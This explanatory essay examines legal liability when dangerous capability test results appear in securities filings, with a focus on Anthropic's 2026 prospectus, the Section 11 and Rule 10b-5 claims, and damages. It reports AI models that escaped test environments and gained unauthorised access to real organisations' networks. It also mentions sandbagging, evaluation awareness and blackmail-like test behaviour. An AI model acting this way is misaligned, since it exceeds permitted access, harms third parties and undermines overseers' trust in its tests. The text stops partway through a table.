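# Legal liability for dangerous capability evaluation results in securities filings

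## Capability tests and securities filings

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help a person build a biological weapon or break into a protected computer network. Large AI developers run these tests around the release of a new model and publish much of what they find on their websites. Several of these developers are publicly traded, so they must file documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors can sue over false or misleading statements in those documents.

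For years, capability test reports and securities filings had little to do with each other. The listed companies that built frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), such as Alphabet and Microsoft, earned most of their money from advertising, software and cloud computing, so a worrying test result was minor relative to the rest of their business. That changed in 2026, when SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June and Anthropic listed in November. Anthropic sells little besides access to its models, so a test result that delays a release holds up its main product.

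### From threat model to threshold

An evaluation starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how, and what the AI would contribute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns individuals or small groups with limited resources who use an AI model to gain access to known kinds of weapons. The other concerns better-resourced teams, perhaps with expert backing, who try to make something new and far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The tests depend on the threat model, because advice that would greatly improve a novice's chances may not help a virologist at all.

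Testers then pick tasks that stand in for steps along the route. They can't test whether a model helps someone build a working weapon by having someone build one, so biological evaluations rely on proxies: written questions about laboratory procedure, planning exercises that experts grade, or trials in which novices attempt a similar but harmless task with and without the model. Cyber evaluations can be more realistic, since a tester can build a copy of a network and let the model attack it.

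The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the most a model can do. They rewrite prompts, give the model tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser, allow it more attempts, or train it further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The result is a score, such as the share of tasks solved or the gap in performance between novices who had the model and those who did not.

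Finally, the developer compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards, restrict release or stop. Most thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, the threshold for known weapons is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The threshold for automated AI research is more numerical. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly trace to automation. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail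 which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so someone has to judge that from the scores.

The February report describes such a decision. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, showed high levels of biological and chemical knowledge. Anthropic kept it under the stricter of its two sets of safeguards, which include filters that screen requests in real time, vetting of users exempt from those filters, and controls against theft of the model. With those safeguards in place, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, it judged that the model could not yet help well-resourced teams and called the risk low "but with substantial uncertainty". These findings date from early 2026, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Still, a company can honestly report both a high capability result and a low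 risk rating, because the rating takes the safeguards into account, and an investor who saw only one of them would get the wrong impression.

A cyber case from August 2026 had the opposite result. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that internal evaluations of Astra, an upcoming model, had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity over the previous few days. OpenAI concluded from these results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that sets the company's thresholds, defines that level roughly as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI reached its conclusion one evening and posted it the next day. Because it had no listed shares at the time, it needed only a web page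 to make the announcement.

### Why a score is a lower bound

The phrase "cannot rule out" is awkward but fits the evidence better than a flat yes or no. Success on a task shows that the model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with different testers, different tools, or more time.

A model's ability is the highest score it could get under any elicitation method, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Testers see only the highest score among the methods they tried, which may be lower than the true maximum but never higher. For example, if a model completes an attack with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5 percent and *k* at 20, that chance is about 64 percent. A report could accurately give either 5 or 64 percent for the same model, but an attacker who can make 20 attempts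 cares about the larger figure.

The bound applies only to the tasks in the test, and those may be easier than the real crime. A faulty grader, or answers that leaked into the training data, can also push a score above the model's real ability. Sandbagging, which OpenAI defines as intentional underperformance, can push a score below it. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the problems for which it is still developing evaluations, and Anthropic's February report discusses whether sandbagging could have distorted its own findings.

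Elicitation also takes money and staff time, and the developer decides how much to spend. Less effort tends to produce a lower and more reassuring score. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' published policies, found provisions on elicitation in seven and on accountability in twelve. So two companies can report the same score after very different amounts of effort. A score can also rise months later, with no change to the model, because someone has found a better way to prompt it, so a statement that was accurate on the day of a filing can become outdated.

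### Where developers publish results

Developers usually publish capability test results in a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards that is separate from their securities filings. Anthropic issues one with each model release. Since February 2026 it has also published Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months and cover the company's activities as a whole, including some models it uses only internally. Under the July policy, a Risk Report sets out the threat models, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and Anthropic's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish a separate analysis.

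Anthropic may redact the public version of a Risk Report to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or withhold dangerous details, but it commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full text. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside the company. Many people can therefore compare what Anthropic knows with what it publishes.

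OpenAI also publishes system cards. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company tracks three categories of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and defines two levels for each, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well.

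Google's equivalent of the system card is the model card, and some models also have a separate safety report. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now at version 3.1, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning evaluations" as the core of the process, followed by a wider analysis and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches the critical level.

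Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and addresses statutes such as California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency at frontier developers, in separate documents. Five versions of the policy took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A company can revise a web page that often, but it has much less freedom to revise a securities filing.

### The forms

Four SEC forms matter most for a US company.

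| Form | When the company files it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 (registration statement) | Before its first public sale of shares | The prospectus, which covers the business, its finances and its risk factors, plus exhibits |
| 10-K (annual report) | Once a year | Audited accounts, a description of the business, risk factors, management's discussion of results |
| 10-Q (quarterly report) | After each of the first three quarters | Unaudited accounts, material changes to the risk factors |
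| 8-K (current report) | Generally within four business days of a listed event, or voluntarily | A short account of the event, often with a press release attached |

A risk factor is a passage that tells investors what could make the investment lose value. A fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably see it as changing the total mix of information. None of the four forms has a line for dangerous capability results. A company that includes such a result does so because it considers the result material, needs it to make another statement accurate, or chooses to include it anyway. Anthropic's prospectus discusses the company's testing.

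SEC staff review an S-1, send comments and ask for changes. When they have finished, the SEC declares the statement effective and the company may sell its shares. In doing so, the SEC does not certify that the contents are true. Anthropic's statement became effective on 18 November 2026, and on the same day Anthropic (2026) announced that 980 million shares would be sold at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total, nearly all of them by the company itself. The announcement adds that the offering "is being made only by means of a prospectus". This standard wording distinguishes the prospectus, on which the company sells its shares, from everything else it publishes, including the web page that carries the announcement.

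A securities filing differs from a web page in several ways. SEC rules prescribe much of its content, and named people take responsibility for it. The chief executive, the senior finance officers and a majority of the directors sign an S-1, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify each 10-K and 10-Q. Anthropic's Risk Reports, by contrast, normally need approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy, and the board receives the report afterwards. The board must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway. A filing also stays in the SEC's public database, and the company corrects it by filing an amendment. Some legal claims apply only to filings, but a system card still carries some legal risk because Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities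 fraud, applies to any public statement that investors rely on.

### Filed, furnished and incorporated

A company can submit information to the SEC by *filing* it or by *furnishing* it. Both methods deliver the information to the SEC and the public through the same system, and the fraud rule applies to both. Only filing exposes the company to additional liability for false or misleading statements under Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

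The distinction matters most for the 8-K, where the company can largely choose which category applies. A listed developer announcing a result like the one for Astra could use Item 7.01, which is for disclosures a company wants to make to the whole market at once, and the information would count as furnished. If the developer used Item 8.01, for other events, the same information would count as filed.

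A company *incorporates by reference* when it makes one document legally part of another by naming it. An established listed company can register new shares on Form S-3, a short form that incorporates its latest 10-K and the reports it files afterwards. A sentence about model testing in an annual report can therefore become part of a registration statement, where Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for material errors without proof of intent. Furnished information is not incorporated unless the company says otherwise. A system card is not part of the registration statement unless the company attaches it as an exhibit, incorporates it, or places a live link to it in the prospectus. SEC guidance from 2000 treated such a link as making the linked material part of the prospectus. Companies commonly print their web address with a notice that the site is not part of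 the filing.

### Which developers file

As of December 2026, six companies that build frontier models, directly or through a subsidiary, report to the SEC: Alphabet (the parent of Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, SpaceX and Anthropic. The first four have done so for many years. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, raised $85 billion in its offering, according to Ma, and its filings now cover xAI's models. Anthropic has been listed for less than three weeks and has not yet filed its first annual report.

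On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had submitted confidential IPO paperwork to the SEC. The statement, reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026), left the timing open because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". SEC staff can review a confidential draft prospectus before the public sees it, but the company must normally file it publicly at least 15 days before it starts to market the shares. Section 11 does not apply until a registration statement becomes effective. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. He told Fortune that, given everything happening with safety, it would be an "ill-advised moment", and that OpenAI needed to be free to take decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising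 Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, but does not name a source.

OpenAI can therefore still publish a result like Astra's without having an SEC filing that could repeat or omit it, but Anthropic and the other five now have such filings. Which rules apply when one of their results moves from a system card into a filing? How might knowing those rules change what a laboratory tests, how hard it looks and what it writes down?

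## What AI companies' filings have said about their tests

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October. In it, the company disclosed that four of its models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported. This version was a draft, and its cover carried the usual notice that the information "is not complete and may be changed". An amendment on 2 November added a sentence about a capability threshold that the company might soon reach.

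### Four models outside the test

The incidents became public well before the filing. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, posted on 30 July, reported three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) identified the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and named Anthropic's evaluation partner, Irregular. Two of the three organisations learned of the access only when Anthropic told them. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of lasting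 harm or stolen data.

The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models. This is normal in these tests because the safeguards would hide the ability being measured.

The fourth case took longer to find. Anthropic's July search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, posted on 9 September 2026, Anthropic explained that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They included an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic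 then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those in a second pass, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

All four incidents had been public on Anthropic's website for more than six weeks when the company filed. If it had filed its prospectus in early August, it would have reported three incidents in good faith, and that count would have been wrong. In its July post, Anthropic promised to update the post if details changed, which is easier than updating a registration statement.

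On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own cyber testing. In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic counts this incident separately from the four incidents above because those all came from evaluations built by one partner and shared one cause. An investor who wanted to know how often Claude models had misbehaved in cyber tests would count all five.

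The incidents are hard to interpret as evidence of capability. They happened on real networks, which no replica fully matches, but Xinhua reported that the models exploited common security weaknesses, not the unknown flaws that characterize OpenAI's Critical level. An investor can therefore learn more from the incidents about control than about the upper limit of what the models can do.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic called the incidents, including the one at the UK institute, a failure of operational security. It also saw two alignment problems in them, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which it had described in earlier system cards. The distinction matters to shareholders because engineers can fix a misconfigured test environment, but a tendency in the model may persist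 when it runs on a customer's network.

### Delays in testing, training and release

The incidents led Anthropic to suspend all cyber evaluations that might reach the public internet while it added safeguards and reviewed its procedures, according to Xinhua. The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 1 September that external cyber testing of unreleased models had restarted after roughly a month. Anthropic gave a safety reason for the suspension, and the sequence of events can be explained without a legal one. The suspension had been public since July, and external testing had resumed nearly two months before the company filed.

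In a separate decision, Anthropic put off pre-training a new base model to strengthen its protection against the theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) called the delay a pause, which could suggest that Anthropic interrupted a run already under way. Both outlets, like Radar Digital, treated the delay as something the filing had revealed, so it was probably the more newsworthy disclosure for investors who already knew about the incidents.

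Anthropic announced another delay less than two weeks after its listing. On 30 November, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company was holding back its newest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei said that he could extend the delay if Anthropic was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

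| What Anthropic held back | How long | Reason it gave | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations that might reach the internet | About a month for external tests of unreleased models | More safeguards and a review of procedures | Company post, 30 July |
| Pre-training of a new base model | More than a month | Protection against theft of the weights | Reported from the registration statement |
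| Release of its newest model | Six weeks, possibly longer | Safeguards against unauthorised hacking | Announcement reported on 30 November |

These decisions may matter more to an investor than a test score. A six-week delay moves sales into a later period, but a score on a biology or hacking test gives no direct information about revenue. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. Anthropic could cite the training delay as an example that had already happened, which gave readers some reason to expect more delays.

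### A threshold in a risk factor

The amendment of 2 November contained a more direct statement about capability. In new risk-factor language quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The phrase appears to correspond to the doubling of progress in the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

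To apply this threshold, Anthropic has to estimate how fast the field or the company is progressing, compare that with an earlier period, and judge how much of the change automation explains. Testers can't measure this by giving a model a set of tasks, as they can for the weapons thresholds. The sentence Rijo quoted gives neither the estimate nor a date. Either 1.5 or 1.9 times the earlier pace could support the word "may", and investors would probably care which it was.

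To know what the sentence says Anthropic might imminently meet, a reader also has to look outside the filing for the definition in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company revises often. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 listed an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes. If the company changes the definition again, a reader who looks it up will find a different test, even though the wording of the registration statement will be the same.

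It is unclear why the sentence appeared in November and not in October. Rijo explained that a first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts, and put this one, which added third-quarter results, in the second group. This doesn't indicate that the SEC asked for the passage on the threshold. Anthropic's estimate may have changed during the week between the two documents, or the company may have decided only then that investors should hear about it.

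The same capability is central to Anthropic's business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the October text, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. As Mowshowitz read it, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Investors could therefore take the November sentence either as good news about the plan or as a warning that extra safety requirements would soon slow the company down.

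### General warnings

Much of the filing's safety material is more general. In *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the 338-page document, 虎嗅网 counted nine safety risk items. Six concern the AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also pointed investors to the Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published plan for its safety work. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quoted the company's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

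The subjects on that list overlap heavily with those of Anthropic's dangerous capability evaluations, but a warning that AI could help someone make a weapon is much less specific than a finding about a particular model. By comparison, the August Risk Report spends about sixty pages on a single threat, misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic argues through a series of claims, for example that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then lists ways the argument could fail. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is in a test and may behave differently as a result, might be more common than Anthropic thinks.

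Those limitations affect how reliable any test result is. If a model can tell a test from real use, a reassuring result may show only how it behaves when tested. An investor who sees a low risk rating without the list of limitations is likely to trust the rating more than Anthropic does.

Older listed developers had warned about AI in their annual reports for years, but in broader terms. In its report for 2018, Alphabet said that products using AI could raise new ethical, technological and legal challenges and so damage its brands. Microsoft's report from the same year mentioned flawed algorithms and biased data. Meta's report for 2023 gave a longer list of risks from generative AI, including harmful content, election misinformation, cybersecurity and export controls. These warnings are about AI products in general, so a company can write them without having run any dangerous capability evaluations,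 and a later test result is unlikely to contradict them.

Anthropic's disclosures about the incidents and the threshold are easier to check, because the incidents have transcripts and the November sentence is based on internal estimates. If either disclosure were wrong, documents inside Anthropic could show it, though that might not be enough for a plaintiff to win a lawsuit.

### How commentators read the filing

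Much of the press treated Anthropic's IPO filing as remarkably frank. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called its contents the "wildest IPO risk factors in history". A chart with the article put the risk section at 69,800 words, about four and a half times the length of the one in Meta's IPO filing. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) also emphasized the section's length, giving it as 90 pages.

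The length of a risk section is weak evidence of frankness about AI, though. The next longest in the chart, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and Meta's filing dates from 2012. Nolan found that Anthropic's 69,800 words also cover matters far removed from safety testing, such as the Pentagon and Amodei's personal reputation. The phrase about existential risk is better evidence, since few companies would choose to include it in a prospectus. Even so, Anthropic had publicly given similar warnings for years, and leaving them out would have been conspicuous.

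Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. Chakravorti wrote that railway manias produced the prospectus and that AI needs a second one. The criticism applies as much to the prospectus format as to the company, because harm to the public belongs among the risk factors mainly when it could hurt the company through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. Anthropic's Risk Reports come fairly close to a prospectus for the public, but Section 11 does not cover them.

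Mowshowitz thought the filing downplayed the danger "quite a lot". In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, because it wants to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal company. He also inferred from the filing that Anthropic would accept embedded outside evaluators even if other companies did not, but would take the other steps in the "Pacing the Frontier" proposal only if the whole industry did.

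He wrote on 28 October, before the amendment added the sentence on accelerated AI research. That sentence weakens his case somewhat, because a company trying to sound normal would have been glad to leave it out, but it doesn't answer his complaint about alignment. Anthropic's August post had named motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm among the causes of the incidents, and "a misconfiguration" would be a much more comfortable explanation to give investors.

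Mowshowitz also described S-1s as mostly repetitious boilerplate, but added that "the parts that count still count". Many of Anthropic's general warnings fit this description because they don't commit the company to any particular test and could appear in every future filing whatever its evaluations found.

He thought Anthropic was understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and this is the easiest of his views to compare with later events. A month after he wrote that, the company delayed its newest model by six weeks and left open a longer delay.

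## Who can be sued, what must be proved and what it costs

Suppose Anthropic's registration statement had become effective in early August 2026, when the company knew of only three of the four cyber-test incidents, and had given investors the wrong count. If the missing incident was material, buyers whose shares then lost value could recover from Anthropic under Section 11 of the Securities Act, even if everyone had acted honestly and with care. A fraud claim under Rule 10b-5 over the same count would almost certainly fail, because nobody meant to deceive and the company's July search, though it missed some transcripts, is hard to call reckless.

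### The claims side by side

Investors can also sue under Section 12(a)(2) of the same act, and the SEC can bring a case of its own.

| Claim | Who can bring it | Possible defendants | State of mind | Link to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | Anyone who bought shares issued under the registration statement | The issuer, everyone who signed, all directors, the underwriters, and experts who consented to be named | Irrelevant for the issuer; the others have a due diligence defense | Defendants must prove that something else caused the loss |
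| Section 12(a)(2) | Buyers in the public offering | Whoever sold them the shares or solicited the sale for gain | Sellers escape if they prove that reasonable care would not have revealed the error | Defendants must prove that something else caused the loss |
| Rule 10b-5, private suit | Anyone who bought or sold the shares | Whoever made the false statement or took part in a scheme to deceive | Scienter | Investors must prove reliance and that the falsehood caused their loss |
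| SEC action | The SEC | The same people, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly gave them substantial help | Scienter for Rule 10b-5; negligence is enough under parts of Section 17(a) | None needed |

Section 11 covers only the registration statement, which must have been accurate on the day it became effective. Buyers do not usually have to show that they read it. They must prove that they relied on it only if they bought after the company had published an earnings statement covering at least the twelve months after the effective date. They have to sue within a year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the error, and within three years of the offering. If a flaw in one of Anthropic's tests comes to light in 2030, nobody will be able to sue over the 2026 prospectus under Section 11.

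That prospectus contains some fairly specific statements about testing. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) quoted one passage on "behavior resembling blackmail" that models had shown in tests and another on the "meaningful assistance" that the most capable models could give people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's system cards describe similar findings in far more detail, but Section 11 does not normally cover the cards.

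Section 12(a)(2) covers statements made anywhere in the sales effort, including outside the registration statement. If an executive told fund managers at a roadshow meeting that a new model had failed every biology task when it had passed several, the fund managers could sue even though the claim appeared nowhere in the prospectus. Successful buyers can return the shares for the purchase price plus interest, or claim damages if they have already sold them. In *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995), the Supreme Court limited the section to public offerings. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that Anthropic was also raising $26 billion in a private placement, with Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia among the buyers. These buyers paid the same $83 a share as the public but have neither of the Securities Act claims. They would have to rely on Rule 10b-5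 or on whatever promises Anthropic made in their contracts.

Rule 10b-5 has the widest reach of the three, but the investor has much more to prove. The investor must show that the defendant made a material false statement or half-truth, with scienter, in connection with a purchase or sale of securities. The investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

Scienter, meaning intent or recklessness, is usually the hardest of these to prove. Under a 1995 statute, the complaint itself must set out facts that support a strong inference of scienter. The Supreme Court explained in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Investors must meet this standard before they can demand internal documents, but the best evidence about a capability test is likely to be internal, such as transcripts, messages between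 testers, or a draft report with a higher score. Anthropic gives its full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, which increases the number of people who could come forward as witnesses and makes it harder for executives to say they did not know what the reports contained.

Reliance is easier to prove. Few shareholders read system cards, but *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) lets courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public statements, and that anyone who bought at that price therefore relied on them indirectly. Defendants can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement had no effect on the price. To prove loss causation, shareholders must show that the price fell because the truth came out, since *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) established that paying an inflated price is not enough.

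The SEC does not have to prove that investors relied on a false statement or lost money. It could sue over a false test result even if the shares rose when the truth emerged. Under two of the three parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which covers offers and sales of securities, it has to prove only negligence. It can therefore bring a case over a careless mistake in an offering document even when private investors could not prove fraud. The SEC can seek civil penalties, court orders and bans on serving as an officer or director, but a penalty does not automatically go to the shareholders.

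### Due diligence

Anthropic's directors and underwriters could defend themselves against a Section 11 claim by proving that they made a reasonable investigation and that, when the registration statement became effective, they reasonably believed it was accurate. The statute's standard for reasonableness is that of "a prudent man in the management of his own property". Anthropic itself could not use this defense, however carefully it had checked the statement.

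In the leading case, *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the underwriters for a builder of bowling alleys had asked management sensible questions but accepted the answers without checking them against contracts and minutes. The court held that this was not an investigation. It also held liable an outside director who had joined the board shortly before the offering and relied on his colleagues.

In the August example, a careful underwriter would have asked how Anthropic counted three incidents and how staff chose which transcripts to search. It could also have had a technical adviser review the selection. The absence of further complaints would have been little reassurance, because most of the organisations already identified had not noticed the access. But Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident only by chance, and a court might well decide that a prudent outsider would have missed it too.

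A director can question a capability score without knowing how to run the test. If a model completed an attack 5 percent of the time, for example, the director can ask how many attempts an attacker would get and how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability. Courts have not yet had to decide how much technical understanding a prudent director of an AI company needs.

The statute also caps an underwriter's liability at the total offering price of the shares it underwrote, and it generally requires outside directors who did not know of the error to pay only in proportion to their fault.

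### Tracing shares to the offering

An investor can sue under Section 11 only over shares that the misleading registration statement covered. The leading case involved Slack, a workplace messaging company that went public in 2019 through a direct listing, in which existing holders sell their shares to the public without an underwritten offering. Slack registered 118 million shares, according to The National Law Review, and another 165 million unregistered shares could trade from the same day, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Slack Technologies v. Pirani*. Fiyyaz Pirani bought shares on the first day and later sued, but could not show whether they were registered.

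The federal appeals court for the western states allowed Pirani's claim to proceed in 2021. Cooley's *Unanimous Supreme Court Decision Limits Scope of Direct Listing Lawsuits* (2023) explained that the court had recognised the tracing problem but treated all the shares in the listing alike. On 1 June 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and held that Section 11 plaintiffs must trace their shares to the registration statement they challenge. The National Law Review noted that this rule applies even when it leaves no buyer able to sue under Section 11. The Supreme Court sent the Section 12(a)(2) claim back to the appeals court, which held in February 2025 that it failed too.

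An ordinary IPO avoids most of this trouble for a while. Underwriters normally insist on a lock-up, which stops employees and early investors from selling for some months, so every share on the market in that period comes from the offering. Baumstein, Vigna and colleagues emphasized the importance of this separation in time in *The Supreme Court Solidifies The Securities Act's Tracing Requirement* (2023).

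Anthropic's lock-up allowed employees, former employees, and directors and officers other than the founders to sell up to 315 million shares in total from the first day of trading, as MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported from the prospectus. By then, the underwriters had used their option to buy extra shares, which increased the offering to 1.127 billion shares. If every eligible holder had sold at once, about 78 percent of the shares on the market would have come from the offering. By early February 2027, after further lock-ups expire, that proportion could be as low as 41 percent, almost the same as in Slack's listing.

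Not all of those holders will sell, but some already have. Rao (2026) disclosed in *SEC Form 4* that Anthropic's chief financial officer had exercised options and sold 830,000 shares on 27 November, at roughly $90 to $92 each. Those shares did not come from the offering, but the buyers probably can't tell. Brokers hold most American shares in a common pool at a central depository, and the records show how many shares each broker's customers own but don't trace a particular share from seller to buyer.

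Investors may not be able to use statistics to trace their shares to an offering. In *Krim v. pcOrder.com* (2005), investors argued that their shares very probably came from an offering because offering shares made up more than 90 percent of the pool. The federal appeals court that covers Texas rejected the argument. Funds that received shares directly from Anthropic's underwriters at $83 can trace them through their account records. People who bought on the open market, even on the first morning, may have only a Rule 10b-5 claim.

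### What a Section 11 claim is worth

For an investor who can trace, Section 11(e) provides a formula. If the investor still holds the shares when the suit begins, damages per share are

*D* = min(*P*, *O*) − *V* − *C*

where *P* is the price the investor paid, *O* is the offering price, *V* is the value of the share when suit is brought, and *C* is whatever part of the difference the defendants prove had other causes. If the investor sold before the suit, the sale price replaces *V*. If the investor sells after the suit but before judgment, the sale price counts only when it reduces the damages. Courts generally take the market price as the value, though they can depart from it, for example when panic has pushed the price unusually low.

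Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83. If a serious error about a capability test came to light and the shares stood at $60 when investors sued, the formula would cap damages at $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion. If the defendants showed that $15 of the fall had other causes, such as a general decline in AI shares, the cap would drop to $8 a share, or about $7.8 billion. Including the underwriters' extra shares, which came from the same offering, would raise the two totals to $25.9 billion and $9.0 billion.

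These amounts are maximums, reached only if every share belongs to someone who can trace it and who files a claim. Most securities class actions settle for a small fraction of the maximum damages. The Enron settlements, long the largest in a securities case, totaled about $7.2 billion. Even so, $22.5 billion is more than a quarter of the roughly $79 billion that Anthropic received, before underwriters' fees, for its part of the 980 million shares.

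The offering price also limits what later buyers can recover. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, and a buyer who paid that price and held until the shares reached $60 would have lost $51.50, but Section 11 measures damages from the offering price of $83. The shares closed at $88.30 on 20 November, so a buyer at the opening price had lost $23.20 on paper within two days of trading but had no Section 11 damages, even if the prospectus proved inaccurate. Section 11 poses little financial risk to Anthropic while the shares stay above $83.

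### What a Rule 10b-5 claim is worth

Courts usually measure Rule 10b-5 damages by inflation per share, the amount by which the false statement raised the price. An investor can recover the inflation at the time of purchase minus any that remained at the time of sale. This amount does not depend on the offering price.

Expert witnesses estimate the inflation with an event study. They measure how far the shares fell on the day the truth came out and subtract the fall that movements in the market and in similar companies' shares would have predicted. If Anthropic's shares fell $11 on the day a concealed test result became public, and falls in other AI shares explained $3 of that, the estimate would be $8. The company might also announce a delayed release that day because the result had crossed a threshold. Investors would argue that the delay resulted from the concealed test result, while the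 company would answer that it was separate news. A 1995 cap also limits damages to the difference between the purchase price and the average price over the 90 days after the truth emerged, so a quick recovery in the shares reduces the claim.

The next table assumes that the false statement inflated the price by $8 from the first day of trading, that the truth has come out, that the shares trade at $60 when investors sue, and that the 90-day cap does not reduce anyone's claim. The Section 11 column shows damages before and after the defendants prove other causes of the loss.

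| Investor | Loss per share | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
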